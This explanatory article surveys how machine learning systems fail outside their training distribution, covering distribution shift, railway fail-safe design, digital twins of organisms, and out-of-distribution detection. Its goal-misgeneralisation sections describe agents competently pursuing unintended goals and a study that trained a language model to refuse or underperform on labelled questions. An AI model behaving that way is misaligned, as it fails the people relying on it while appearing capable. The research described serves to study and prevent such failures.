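# Graceful failure outside the training distribution, in AI systems and in digital twins of organisms

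## What it means to fail gracefully outside the training distribution

A machine learning model fails gracefully when its errors on inputs unlike its training data do limited harm. Its accuracy might decline slowly, its output might indicate uncertainty, or a simpler and safer behaviour might take over. It fails badly when a wrong output looks as normal and confident as a right one. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, were writing about the problem by 2016, using cleaning robots and power grids as examples. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) extended the concern to digital twins of organisms, which are models fitted to data from an animal, or part of one, to predict how it will respond.

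### Training distributions and how they shift

Developers train such models by collecting inputs, such as photographs, pairing each with the right answer, and using a fitting procedure to adjust the model until its average error on those pairs is small. But they want a small error on future cases. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) sets out the standard reasoning that connects the two. The goal is to minimise the risk, R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], where the loss L measures how far the model's prediction h(X) falls from the right answer Y, and the risk is the expected loss over all the inputs and answers that could come up. Developers don't have access to that full distribution, so they minimise the average loss over m collected examples. Mathematicians have proved that this average approaches the true risk as m grows, provided the examples come from the same distribution as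 the future cases.

A model's training distribution describes which kinds of input it learned from and how often each occurred. For example, a carmaker might train a model on camera footage of daytime roads to detect pedestrians and apply the brakes. The footage shows a lot of dry tarmac and clear light, some rain, and no snow. If the car then drives into a snowstorm, the model receives inputs from outside its training distribution.

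*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the training distribution p₀ and the distribution the model meets in use p*. A distribution shift is a difference between the two. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input that differs in a relevant way from the training inputs. Not every difference is relevant. No two frames of video are identical, and a car in an unfamiliar shade of blue need not cause errors in a model that finds cars by their shape. A distribution can also shift without any OOD inputs. If a town has twice as many cyclists as the training footage, cyclists appear more often than they did in training, even though each image looks ordinary.

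A shift can change p(x), how often each input x occurs, or p(y|x), the probability of each answer y given that input. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night, when brightness and contrast change but the correct labels stay the same.

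Snow does much the same to the carmaker's pedestrian finder. Flakes speckle the image and heavy coats blur the outlines of bodies, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". For a braking component that receives only the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, snow causes a concept shift, because the same input now requires a different output. At 50 km/h, a gap of 30 metres is enough to stop on dry tarmac but may well not be on packed snow. For systems that learn by trial and error, Hodge and colleagues similarly distinguish changes in what the system observes, such as nightfall, from changes in how the world responds to its actions, such as a change in tyre friction.

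The classification depends partly on what the designers count as input. If the braking component has a camera view of the white road, the change in friction becomes visible in x, and much of the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down when the old and new inputs do not cover the same range. Training footage without snow does not establish how snowy images relate to right answers. There is then no old relation to compare with the new one, and the claim that p(y|x) "stayed the same" is an assumption that the training data cannot support.

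A common correction, if p(y|x) is constant, is to reweight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x) so that the old data match the new conditions. Suppose snow fills one frame in a thousand in training and one in ten on winter roads. Each snowy frame then gets a weight of 100, and the result depends heavily on a few images. If the training data contain no snowy frames, there is nothing to reweight. Amodei and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates becomes very large or even infinite unless p₀ and p* are close together. They also call the assumption that p(y|x) is constant untestable, since checking it would require correct answers for the new inputs, which developers usually lack.

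Researchers don't use these terms consistently. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for the appearance of new classes, such as when a model with no label for snowploughs encounters one. Hodge and colleagues call that a label shift and use "concept shift" only when the definition of a label changes.

They also distinguish the training distribution from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle's makers intend it to drive. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. Snow is outside the domain of a car sold only for dry climates. But if a company sells a car in Norway and filmed mostly in summer, snow is a condition it promised to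 handle and gave the model little chance to learn.

### Generalising well, failing gracefully, failing silently

Return to the snowstorm, and let a pedestrian in a pale coat step off the kerb.

In the best case, the model finds the pedestrian and the car brakes in time. This is OOD generalisation, which means performing well on inputs unlike the training data. Mineault and colleagues link it to representations that keep an object's features separate. A system that has learned shape, colour and texture as independent features can recognise a pink elephant without having seen one. Similarly, a system that has learned the outline of a person independently of the background has a fair chance of recognising a person against snow.

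Now suppose that the model misses the pedestrian. It classifies the road as clear, with the same score of, say, 0.98 that it would give an empty street in June, and the car holds its speed. This failure is silent because nothing in the output distinguishes it from a correct answer, so nothing prompts the driver or the rest of the software to intervene. Amodei and colleagues had seen this pattern themselves in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones but were often still highly confident in their errors. They add that a safety check can fail in the same way if it depends on a learned model. A second network that checks whether the route is clear may be just as wrong in the snow as the first.

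A graceful failure starts from the same weakness. The model cannot interpret the scene reliably, but its score drops to 0.55, and the car slows down, prompts the driver to take over or stops somewhere out of the traffic. A failure can also be graceful because performance declines gradually. If a model loses distant pedestrians as the snow thickens but still detects the near ones, a car at low speed can still respond to those detections. A model that detects everyone up to a certain density of snow and no one beyond it leaves the car with no detections to respond to once the snow passes that density.

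How often a model is right is separate from what happens when it is wrong. A driving model that reads 95 per cent of snowy frames correctly generalises rather well but may still fail silently on the other 5 per cent, while a model that is useless in snow can fail gracefully if the car reliably does not drive in it. Amodei and colleagues say a model should often perform well on the new distribution and should also detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act conservatively or request human input. Mineault and colleagues instead describe robustness as performing well *or* failing gracefully on unfamiliar inputs.

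Whether a failure is graceful depends on the whole system and its surroundings as well as the model's output. A score of 0.55 protects nobody if no other part of the car uses it, and a complete stop that is harmless in a car park may be dangerous on a motorway.

### Fail-safe signals and degraded computers

Railway engineers worked on an early version of this problem. In 1870 William Robinson installed an automatic signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. According to the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922), the wheels of a passing train worked a lever that closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger, and a second lever farther along set it back to clear. The system worked as intended, and Robinson then looked for its weak points. If a train broke in two, the front half would clear the signal while the rear half was still on the line. If a wire broke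 or the battery died, the signal showed "all clear" to every train.

His solution, patented in the United States in 1872, reversed the logic. A battery sends a continuous current through the rails of a section of track, which keeps a relay magnetised and the signal at clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current from the relay, and a counterweight moves the signal to danger. A dead battery or a broken wire has the same effect. The equipment fails as often as before, but the usual failures now stop traffic instead of letting it through.

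In *Fail Safe* (1967), a paper read to fellow signal engineers, the London Transport engineer H. W. Hadaway remarked that the term "fail-safe" had no generally accepted definition. He proposed defining it as a design quality of signalling equipment, and of the system around it, that under failure conditions "will provide safety for traffic". He acknowledged that circuits designed to stay safe when a wire breaks are still exposed to a rarer fault, in which stray current from a neighbouring circuit can hold a signal at clear. He also drew a deliberately bad circuit, designed only to save power, that would show a false green if a wire broke but would correctly turn red under a stray current. A design is therefore fail-safe only with respect to particular faults, and someone has to decide which faults to cover.

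Computing added the idea of graceful degradation, which a dictionary entry on *fail-soft* describes as a computer system continuing to provide a reduced level of service after a single fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, classifies failures in more detail. A partial failure can leave a system in a degraded mode, such as slow service, limited service or emergency service only. A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit of the system working properly. The paper also distinguishes signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones, and notes that the warning mechanism can itself fail by raising false alarms or missing real failures.

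Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers no output at all, which is often a fairly safe way to fail. In machine learning, though, the term usually means a bad output without a warning, which Avižienis and colleagues call an "unsignalled failure".

Varshney explicitly brought the older tradition into machine learning. He lists electrical fuses, dead man's switches on trains and safety valves on boilers as devices that leave a system safe when it fails, and matches them with the reject option, in which a model declines to give a prediction and a person examines the case instead. He warns, however, that the usual trigger for rejection is unreliable far from the training data. Developers commonly treat inputs near a classifier's boundary between classes as doubtful, but where there were no training examples, the position of the boundary reflects only the assumptions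 built into the model. A snowy image can therefore fall far from the boundary and look like an easy case, even though no training data supports that.

The comparison with railways can hide the fact that the snowstorm, unlike a broken wire, breaks nothing in the carmaker's model. Every calculation runs as it did in June. The nearest match in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues is a fault of omission in the specification, because the description of the environment was incomplete. Robinson could list the parts of his signal that might fail, but listing everything a camera might see is much harder.

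### Digital twins of organisms

Mineault and colleagues distinguish several kinds of model that try to reproduce what a nervous system does.

A sensory digital twin is a network trained to predict how an animal's neurons respond to sights, sounds or other stimuli. Typically, researchers show mice thousands of natural images while recording from thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. They then train a network to predict each neuron's response from the image, sometimes adding the animal's eye position and pupil size as inputs.

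An embodied digital twin is a learned simulation of an animal's brain and body acting in a virtual environment. In one example, a neural network moves the limbs of a simulated rat to imitate real rats. A sensory twin predicts only the neural response to a stimulus, but an embodied twin must also predict how the animal moves and how each movement changes what it senses next.

Biophysically detailed models are built from the bottom up, starting with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections, and adding the electrical and chemical behaviour of individual cells. Mineault and colleagues reserve the word "twin" for sensory and embodied models, but biophysically detailed models are also twins in the broader sense of models fitted to an organism's data to predict its responses.

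An out-of-distribution input for a sensory twin can simply be an unfamiliar kind of image. Suppose researchers train a twin of a mouse only on photographs of natural scenes and then show it random black and white dots. The network predicts a firing rate for every neuron, as it does for any image. If the mouse's real neurons respond quite differently, the twin has failed silently, because its output gives no sign of the error. A twin that attached a much wider margin of error to its predictions for the dots would be no more accurate, but a researcher could tell that the experiment still had to be run on a real mouse.

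## Why graceful failure is treated as a requirement for safe AI

AI safety researchers began asking for graceful failure with systems such as self-driving cars and power grid controllers in mind. These systems act on their predictions immediately, often before anyone could check them. A researcher who doubts a digital twin's prediction, by contrast, can test it on a real mouse.

### How the requirement developed

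In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed distributional change among five practical research problems about accidents. Some of the five arise because a designer writes down the wrong objective. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. Under distributional change, a system with a correct objective can still make bad decisions because its training data were insufficient or poorly chosen. The paper's imaginary cleaning robot learns on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, and then uses them in an office. If it has never seen a pet, it may also try to wash an office pet with soap.

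Amodei and colleagues also explained why engineers can't simply forbid each bad outcome. A robot helicopter can carry a fixed rule to climb when it gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. A system that runs a power grid can fail in far too many ways for designers to write a rule for each. They therefore wanted better ways to detect failures on new inputs, and eventually "statistical assurances about how often they'll happen".

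A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test worlds for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper divided safety problems into specification and robustness, and put distributional shift under robustness. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third area, assurance, in the first post on the safety research blog of DeepMind, the AI company where Leike worked. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) quoted their view that the three areas are broad enough to classify both current and future research.

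Specification is about whether a system's objective matches what people want from it, and assurance is about whether people can check that it works as intended. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same division and describes robustness as staying within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. A system can stay within safe limits without giving the right answer, so this definition allows failures that do little harm.

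Mineault and colleagues adopted DeepMind's framework in 2024 and included graceful failure in the definition of robustness. They also covered inputs an attacker has designed to cause errors, and they expected a robust system to track its own uncertainty. A car that stops safely in every snowstorm would count as robust under this definition but would not meet the stricter 2016 standard.

### Why training cannot cover every case

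Graceful failure is treated as a requirement because AI systems in use receive inputs they did not encounter in training. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, describes neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays but did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The world also keeps changing, so a system may face situations that did not exist when it was trained.

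Developers can't collect examples of every situation in advance because the number of cases grows too fast. If ten road conditions matter, such as weather, light, road surface and traffic, and each has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. One minute of footage for each would take about 18.6 years to record, and an eleventh condition would raise the total to about 93 years. Some of the most dangerous combinations are also very rare, so a camera car could drive for a long time without recording them.

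A model doesn't need to see every combination. If each condition has the same effect whatever the others are, footage of the 50 individual values might be enough. There are only 1,125 pairs of values to cover. The difficult combinations are those whose effect is hard to predict from their parts, such as low sun on wet tarmac just after road workers have repainted the lanes. Developers don't know beforehand which combinations those are, so they have to rely on the model to generalise.

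Plaut argues that no model can always generalise correctly, because the training data sometimes don't contain the answer. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients, and then finds a vase there when in use. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral as far as the training data show. Adding vases to the data would fix this case, but other unfamiliar cases would remain. Constant human supervision would help, but people may be too slow or too few. A second AI system acting as supervisor could also misjudge the vase.

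Some errors are certain in practice, so designers have to plan for what happens when they occur. The total harm depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, how often the system gets them wrong, and how bad each error is. Suppose a fleet of cars makes a million trips a day, one trip in 10,000 includes something unfamiliar, and the software misjudges 5 per cent of those, which makes five errors a day. Better training can reduce that number, but until it reaches zero, the car's behaviour in those cases determines whether people are delayed or hurt.

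Plaut proposes training agents to recognise when they are uncertain or in unfamiliar situations, ask a person for help, and act cautiously until the help arrives. He doesn't claim that this covers all of AI safety. Some faults were already present in training but went unnoticed, and some harms come from several agents interacting even though each behaves safely on its own.

### Larger training sets

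One reply to the coverage argument, which has some merit, is that developers now train on so much data that few inputs are really new. A co-author of the 2016 paper had found that speech recognisers trained on several distributions coped better with a new one, and large language models learn from far more varied text than any earlier system. But Plaut points out that developers often don't publish this data, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what is unfamiliar to a given model.

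The last stages of training also use much narrower data. Developers usually finish training a language model on a selected set of tasks and expect the improvement to carry over to others. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which it does not carry over. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half of the answers came from a character called Alice, who answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and half came from Bob, who does the reverse. The trained model answered as each character about half of the time.

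The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers on A questions only. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65 per cent, while its accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model could still answer them, but the reward had favoured Alice, who refuses B questions. In another version the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the results for 2025 but left the model underperforming on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not improve the results for 2027.

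Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviours and present the models as proof that such failures can exist. The experiments don't establish how common the failures are in ordinary training, but they do show that more training does not necessarily help on every related task. More data makes unfamiliar inputs rarer, but a system still needs to respond safely to those that remain.

### Errors on familiar inputs and gradual decline

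People often call neural networks brittle, meaning that they work well within certain bounds and break quickly outside them. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, disputed both claims. If he is right, the emphasis on unfamiliar inputs may be misplaced.

Lohn compared the error rates of AI systems with the failure rates that safety standards aim for. In aviation, these targets range from about one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one image in a hundred, even on photographs from the same collection as their training data. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet even the most lenient aviation target.

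Lohn then tested how fast performance declines by altering a thousand photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covered patches, each at ten strengths. Five existing networks classified the altered images without retraining. As the blur increased, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches, which he compares to snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area. Some other changes caused a more sudden drop. He still concluded that the decline is gradual overall and not starkly different from that of humans, although he did not test people on these images.

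Lohn cites published results for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. It got 3.1 per cent of words wrong on one set of clear newspaper readings, compared with 5 per cent for people. On real noisy recordings, it got 21.6 per cent wrong, compared with 11.8 per cent for people. Lohn acknowledges that the recogniser's training data may have included noise similar to that in the recordings, so they may not have been fully out of distribution.

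The high error rate on familiar inputs strengthens the case for planning around errors. It also means that a fallback that responds only to unfamiliar inputs would miss the ordinary mistakes. Lohn recommends systems that stay safe even though their AI components fail often. Automotive standards already allow a similar approach, since engineers can meet the strictest safety level by combining two independent components that each meet only a lower one.

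His evidence of gradual decline is less reassuring, because it concerns accuracy, not confidence. If a network's accuracy falls from 80 to 40 per cent while its confidence scores stay the same, it declines gradually but still fails silently. Testers can also increase blur and darkness step by step, but they have no such scale for the cleaning robot's first encounter with a pet.

### The costs of caution

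A system that stops whenever it is unsure can be very safe but of little use. Plaut and his colleagues measured this trade-off in language model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, and another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Instructions that specified exactly when to quit a risky task raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. Instructions that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17.

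So caution had little downside in this test. Plaut notes that the study didn't test instructions that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may not come from quitting itself. The study also used only one set of tasks. Someone who abandons a simulated task loses little, but a delivery company could lose a lot of money if its vans stopped several times a day. Plaut expects commercial pressure to push some companies to deploy agents that nobody can adequately supervise.

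An agent can't learn by trial and error how cautious to be when a mistake is permanent. Plaut gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying things finds out which is which after it is too late to switch. Plaut and his co-authors proved that an agent with access to a mentor can do better, if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Their algorithm asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Over time, its rate of requests and its average shortfall relative to the mentor both approach zero. The proof assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, an assumption Plaut calls unrealistic.

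In some situations no cautious option exists. Lohn describes a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger. The car can't hand over control, so it has to swerve or stay on course however strange the scene is. Detecting that the scene is unfamiliar has limited value here, because the car's safety depends on how well it drives in that scene. Graceful failure therefore can't replace good generalisation in such systems.

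### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

All of this assumes that a failing system shows some sign of trouble, or could learn to, but a system can also go wrong while acting skilfully. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and the only reward was 10 points for reaching it. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

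Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They use "goal" to describe a pattern in behaviour, where the agent acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one in training. Their formal definition requires that, in the new environment, the agent earns little reward and its path τ is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

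Ordinary test scores can hide the problem by making failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent, by running into it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) connect these results to the distinction between benign and malign failures that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018. In a benign failure, a system does not cope with a new situation and performs poorly. In a malign failure, it remains capable but pursues an unintended objective. Even a benign failure can kill someone if the system is driving a car. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation, which is the malign kind, potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can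 use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), when an agent carries out a long task, even a small gap between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone detects it.

The most serious objection is that a fallback triggered by signs of confusion may never start. Plaut and his colleagues tested this in CoinRun by letting the agent hand over to an expert. Two fairly sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. They suspect that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is too subtle a change for such methods to detect. Asking when the agent's highest action probability was low worked moderately well. Asking with a fixed probability at every step also worked moderately well, but only because the agent's wrong goal,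 running to the wall, does no harm in this game and leaves time for a request. If the wrong goal were harmful, help could come too late.

Better training data can prevent some of these failures. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. In a replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

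Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain mathematically why a few examples that distinguish the intended goal from a similar one matter. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and let α be the small fraction of training mazes in which the cheese is not in its usual corner. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to that corner scores at most α below the best possible average, or 0.01 if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score may therefore produce this mouse whenever α ≤ ε.

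Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese then keeps getting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure. The practical versions reduced it but didn't always eliminate it. The proof assumes that developers can generate the situations that reveal the failure and reward the right behaviour in them, so the coverage problem remains for any situation their simulator can't produce.

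It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Plaut knew of demonstrations only in video games, but *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a mild case in Gopher, a language model. Gopher had learned to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression, and it asked questions even when there were no unknowns.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models tend to fail consistently, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or erratically. They ran each question at least 30 times on models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and split the error into bias², the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady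 pursuit of a wrong goal.

That would be fairly good news for graceful failure. Erratic errors can be detected because repeated runs disagree, and averaging several answers reduced the variance in these tests, though not the bias. But an agent usually can't repeat an irreversible action to see whether it would choose differently. The tasks also had clear right answers and well-matched objectives, so they offered little opportunity to observe a wrong goal.

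If developers cannot reliably detect a failure as it happens, they might instead predict how a system will behave in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from the training history alone, though only in small mazes with a handful of features.

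Researchers could also examine the model's internal workings. Christiano argued that a malign failure must use abilities the model already used in training, which gives researchers something to look for before deployment. A forum discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, considered a stronger conjecture, that a model too far from its training data to pursue the intended goal would not act intelligently either. One participant accepted that the machinery must already run in training but denied that it must aim at the same goal elsewhere. CoinRun supports that reply, because the agent still jumped skillfully in the new levels but did not pursue the coin.

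## How neural networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, and how these are detected

A neural network has no separate procedure for unfamiliar inputs and always produces an output in the usual format. Whether that output looks odd enough for a human driver or another program to notice depends on the network's design and training, and on how the input differs from the training data.

### Straight lines beyond the data

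Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a bend. A network of these units divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each one, f(x) = Vx + a, where V holds the slopes and a is a constant. Training places the bends where the data curve. Because there are finitely many bends, moving away from the data in any one direction eventually passes the last of them, and the output follows a straight line from there on.

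Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, illustrate this with networks that learn the curve x² from examples between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 at the edge of the data, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and about 1,200 instead of 40,000 at x = 200. The smoother GELU units common in today's language models have the same problem, and a GELU network returned about 1,100 at x = 200. Networks of sigmoid units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit, flatten out instead, and the one in this test levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that such networks approach a constant exponentially fast towards the border of their training data. A straight continuation is correct only if the true relationship is also straight,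 so a ReLU network can extrapolate almost perfectly for |x|, which is two straight lines.

Linear extrapolation makes a classifier falsely confident. The network computes a score f_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j). With two classes, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. Suppose the "clear road" score exceeds the "pedestrian" score by 2 at the edge of the training data, which gives a confidence of 88 per cent. If both scores continue to change linearly until the gap is 10, the confidence rises to 99.995 per cent, even though the input is only farther from the training data and provides no more evidence of a clear road.

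*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100 per cent. The proof requires only that no two classes' scores have identical slopes in a region, a condition that trained networks almost always meet. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this. If the constant is 5, the gap between the top score and the others has to reach 50 instead of 10 to give the same confidence, and it eventually does because it keeps growing with α.

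The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover photographs, whose pixels have a fixed range of brightness. Other network designs avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues proved that in radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to stored training examples, confidence becomes nearly equal for all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to an ordinary network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

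### Drift towards an average answer

For images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a pattern that is nearly the opposite. They trained networks on eight datasets with three kinds of loss, then tested them on altered or unusual versions of the data, such as noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by different customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier that was, the closer the networks' outputs came to a single constant,

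f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i).

f* is the answer that gives the lowest average loss on the training data without looking at the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, f* is a probability of 10 per cent for each class. For a network that predicts a number with a margin of error, f* is the average of the training answers, with a wide margin.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. A trained layer responds strongly to the few directions in which the features of the training data vary. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from one layer to the next. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds regardless of the input. They found that the biases alone produce an output close to f*.

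There were exceptions. Handwritten digits altered to fool the network gave stronger signals than ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from f*. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the average when the photographs were blurred, but gave higher ages when they were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They can't fully explain when the drift occurs.

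Whether the constant is a cautious answer also depends on the training loss. In one test, a system earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images got noisier, while an ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible middling answer may be more dangerous than a wildly wrong one because it arouses less suspicion.

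According to Rocha and colleagues, outputs grow without limit only in networks that can produce any number and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. They expect outputs to drift towards a constant when inputs have many dimensions, as images do, and when softmax or normalisation limits the outputs. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved part of this for infinitely wide networks in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Without normalisation, some training sets make the output grow without limit, but a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps it within bounds for every training set. Their experiments with ordinary networks were consistent with this.

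But normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the drift in image networks that had none. Hein and colleagues also moved away from the data differently, by making the same input larger, whereas Kang and colleagues added noise or changed the style of a picture. A bounded output doesn't prevent high confidence either. If normalisation limits the gap between two class scores to 10, the confidence can still reach 99.995 per cent.

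### Generators that make any input look normal

Some newer systems generate predictions much as image generators make pictures. In flow matching, a popular method for robot control and weather forecasting, the model starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a finished output. At each step, a network computes the direction and speed, v(x, t, c), from the current state x, the time t and a condition c. In a weather model, c could be the current temperature map, and the output could be the map six hours later.

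Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, found that flow-based conditional models turn almost any condition into a plausible output. Training favours straight, smooth paths and makes the velocity change only slightly when the condition changes slightly. An impossible condition close to a possible one therefore follows nearly the same path to an equally plausible output.

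To test a forecasting model on invalid inputs, researchers took historical temperature maps and added hot spots to regions that had always been cold, which violates the physics of heat. The standard model still produced ordinary-looking forecasts. The researchers then compared ways to detect the invalid inputs using the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random invalid input as stranger than a random valid one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The likelihood the model assigned to its own output scored 0.51, and the amount of bending in its path scored 0.60. Disagreement among three separately trained models scored 0.86, but only 0.69 on a simpler artificial problem.

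The researchers therefore trained the model to produce crooked paths for invalid conditions. This raised the AUROC to 0.99 on the weather maps and left forecasts for valid inputs about as accurate as before. The training requires invalid examples, which the researchers made by slightly altering valid ones. The method worked less well when invalid inputs resembled valid ones. A model meant for handwritten digits detected pictures of clothing as invalid with an AUROC of up to 0.99, but Japanese characters with an AUROC of at most 0.89.

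Silent extrapolation also occurs in models that don't use flow matching. Tsakonas and colleagues cite FourCastNet, a neural weather model. When researchers trained a version on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, it predicted mild conditions as a Category 5 storm approached.

### How detectors score an input

A network's output on an unfamiliar input often looks normal, so developers compute a separate score for how unusual the input is. Using a trained network, they score familiar inputs that they kept out of training and choose a threshold that most of these inputs pass, often 95 per cent. In use, the system flags any input that doesn't pass. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, point out that even a perfect score would not specify what to predict instead.

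The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the confidence in the winning class:

s(x) = max_k p_k(x).

The system flags inputs for which s is low. This requires no extra computation because the network already computes the probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method often performs as well as much more elaborate scores. It works to the extent that outputs move towards f*, and it fails when confidence rises with distance from the training data.

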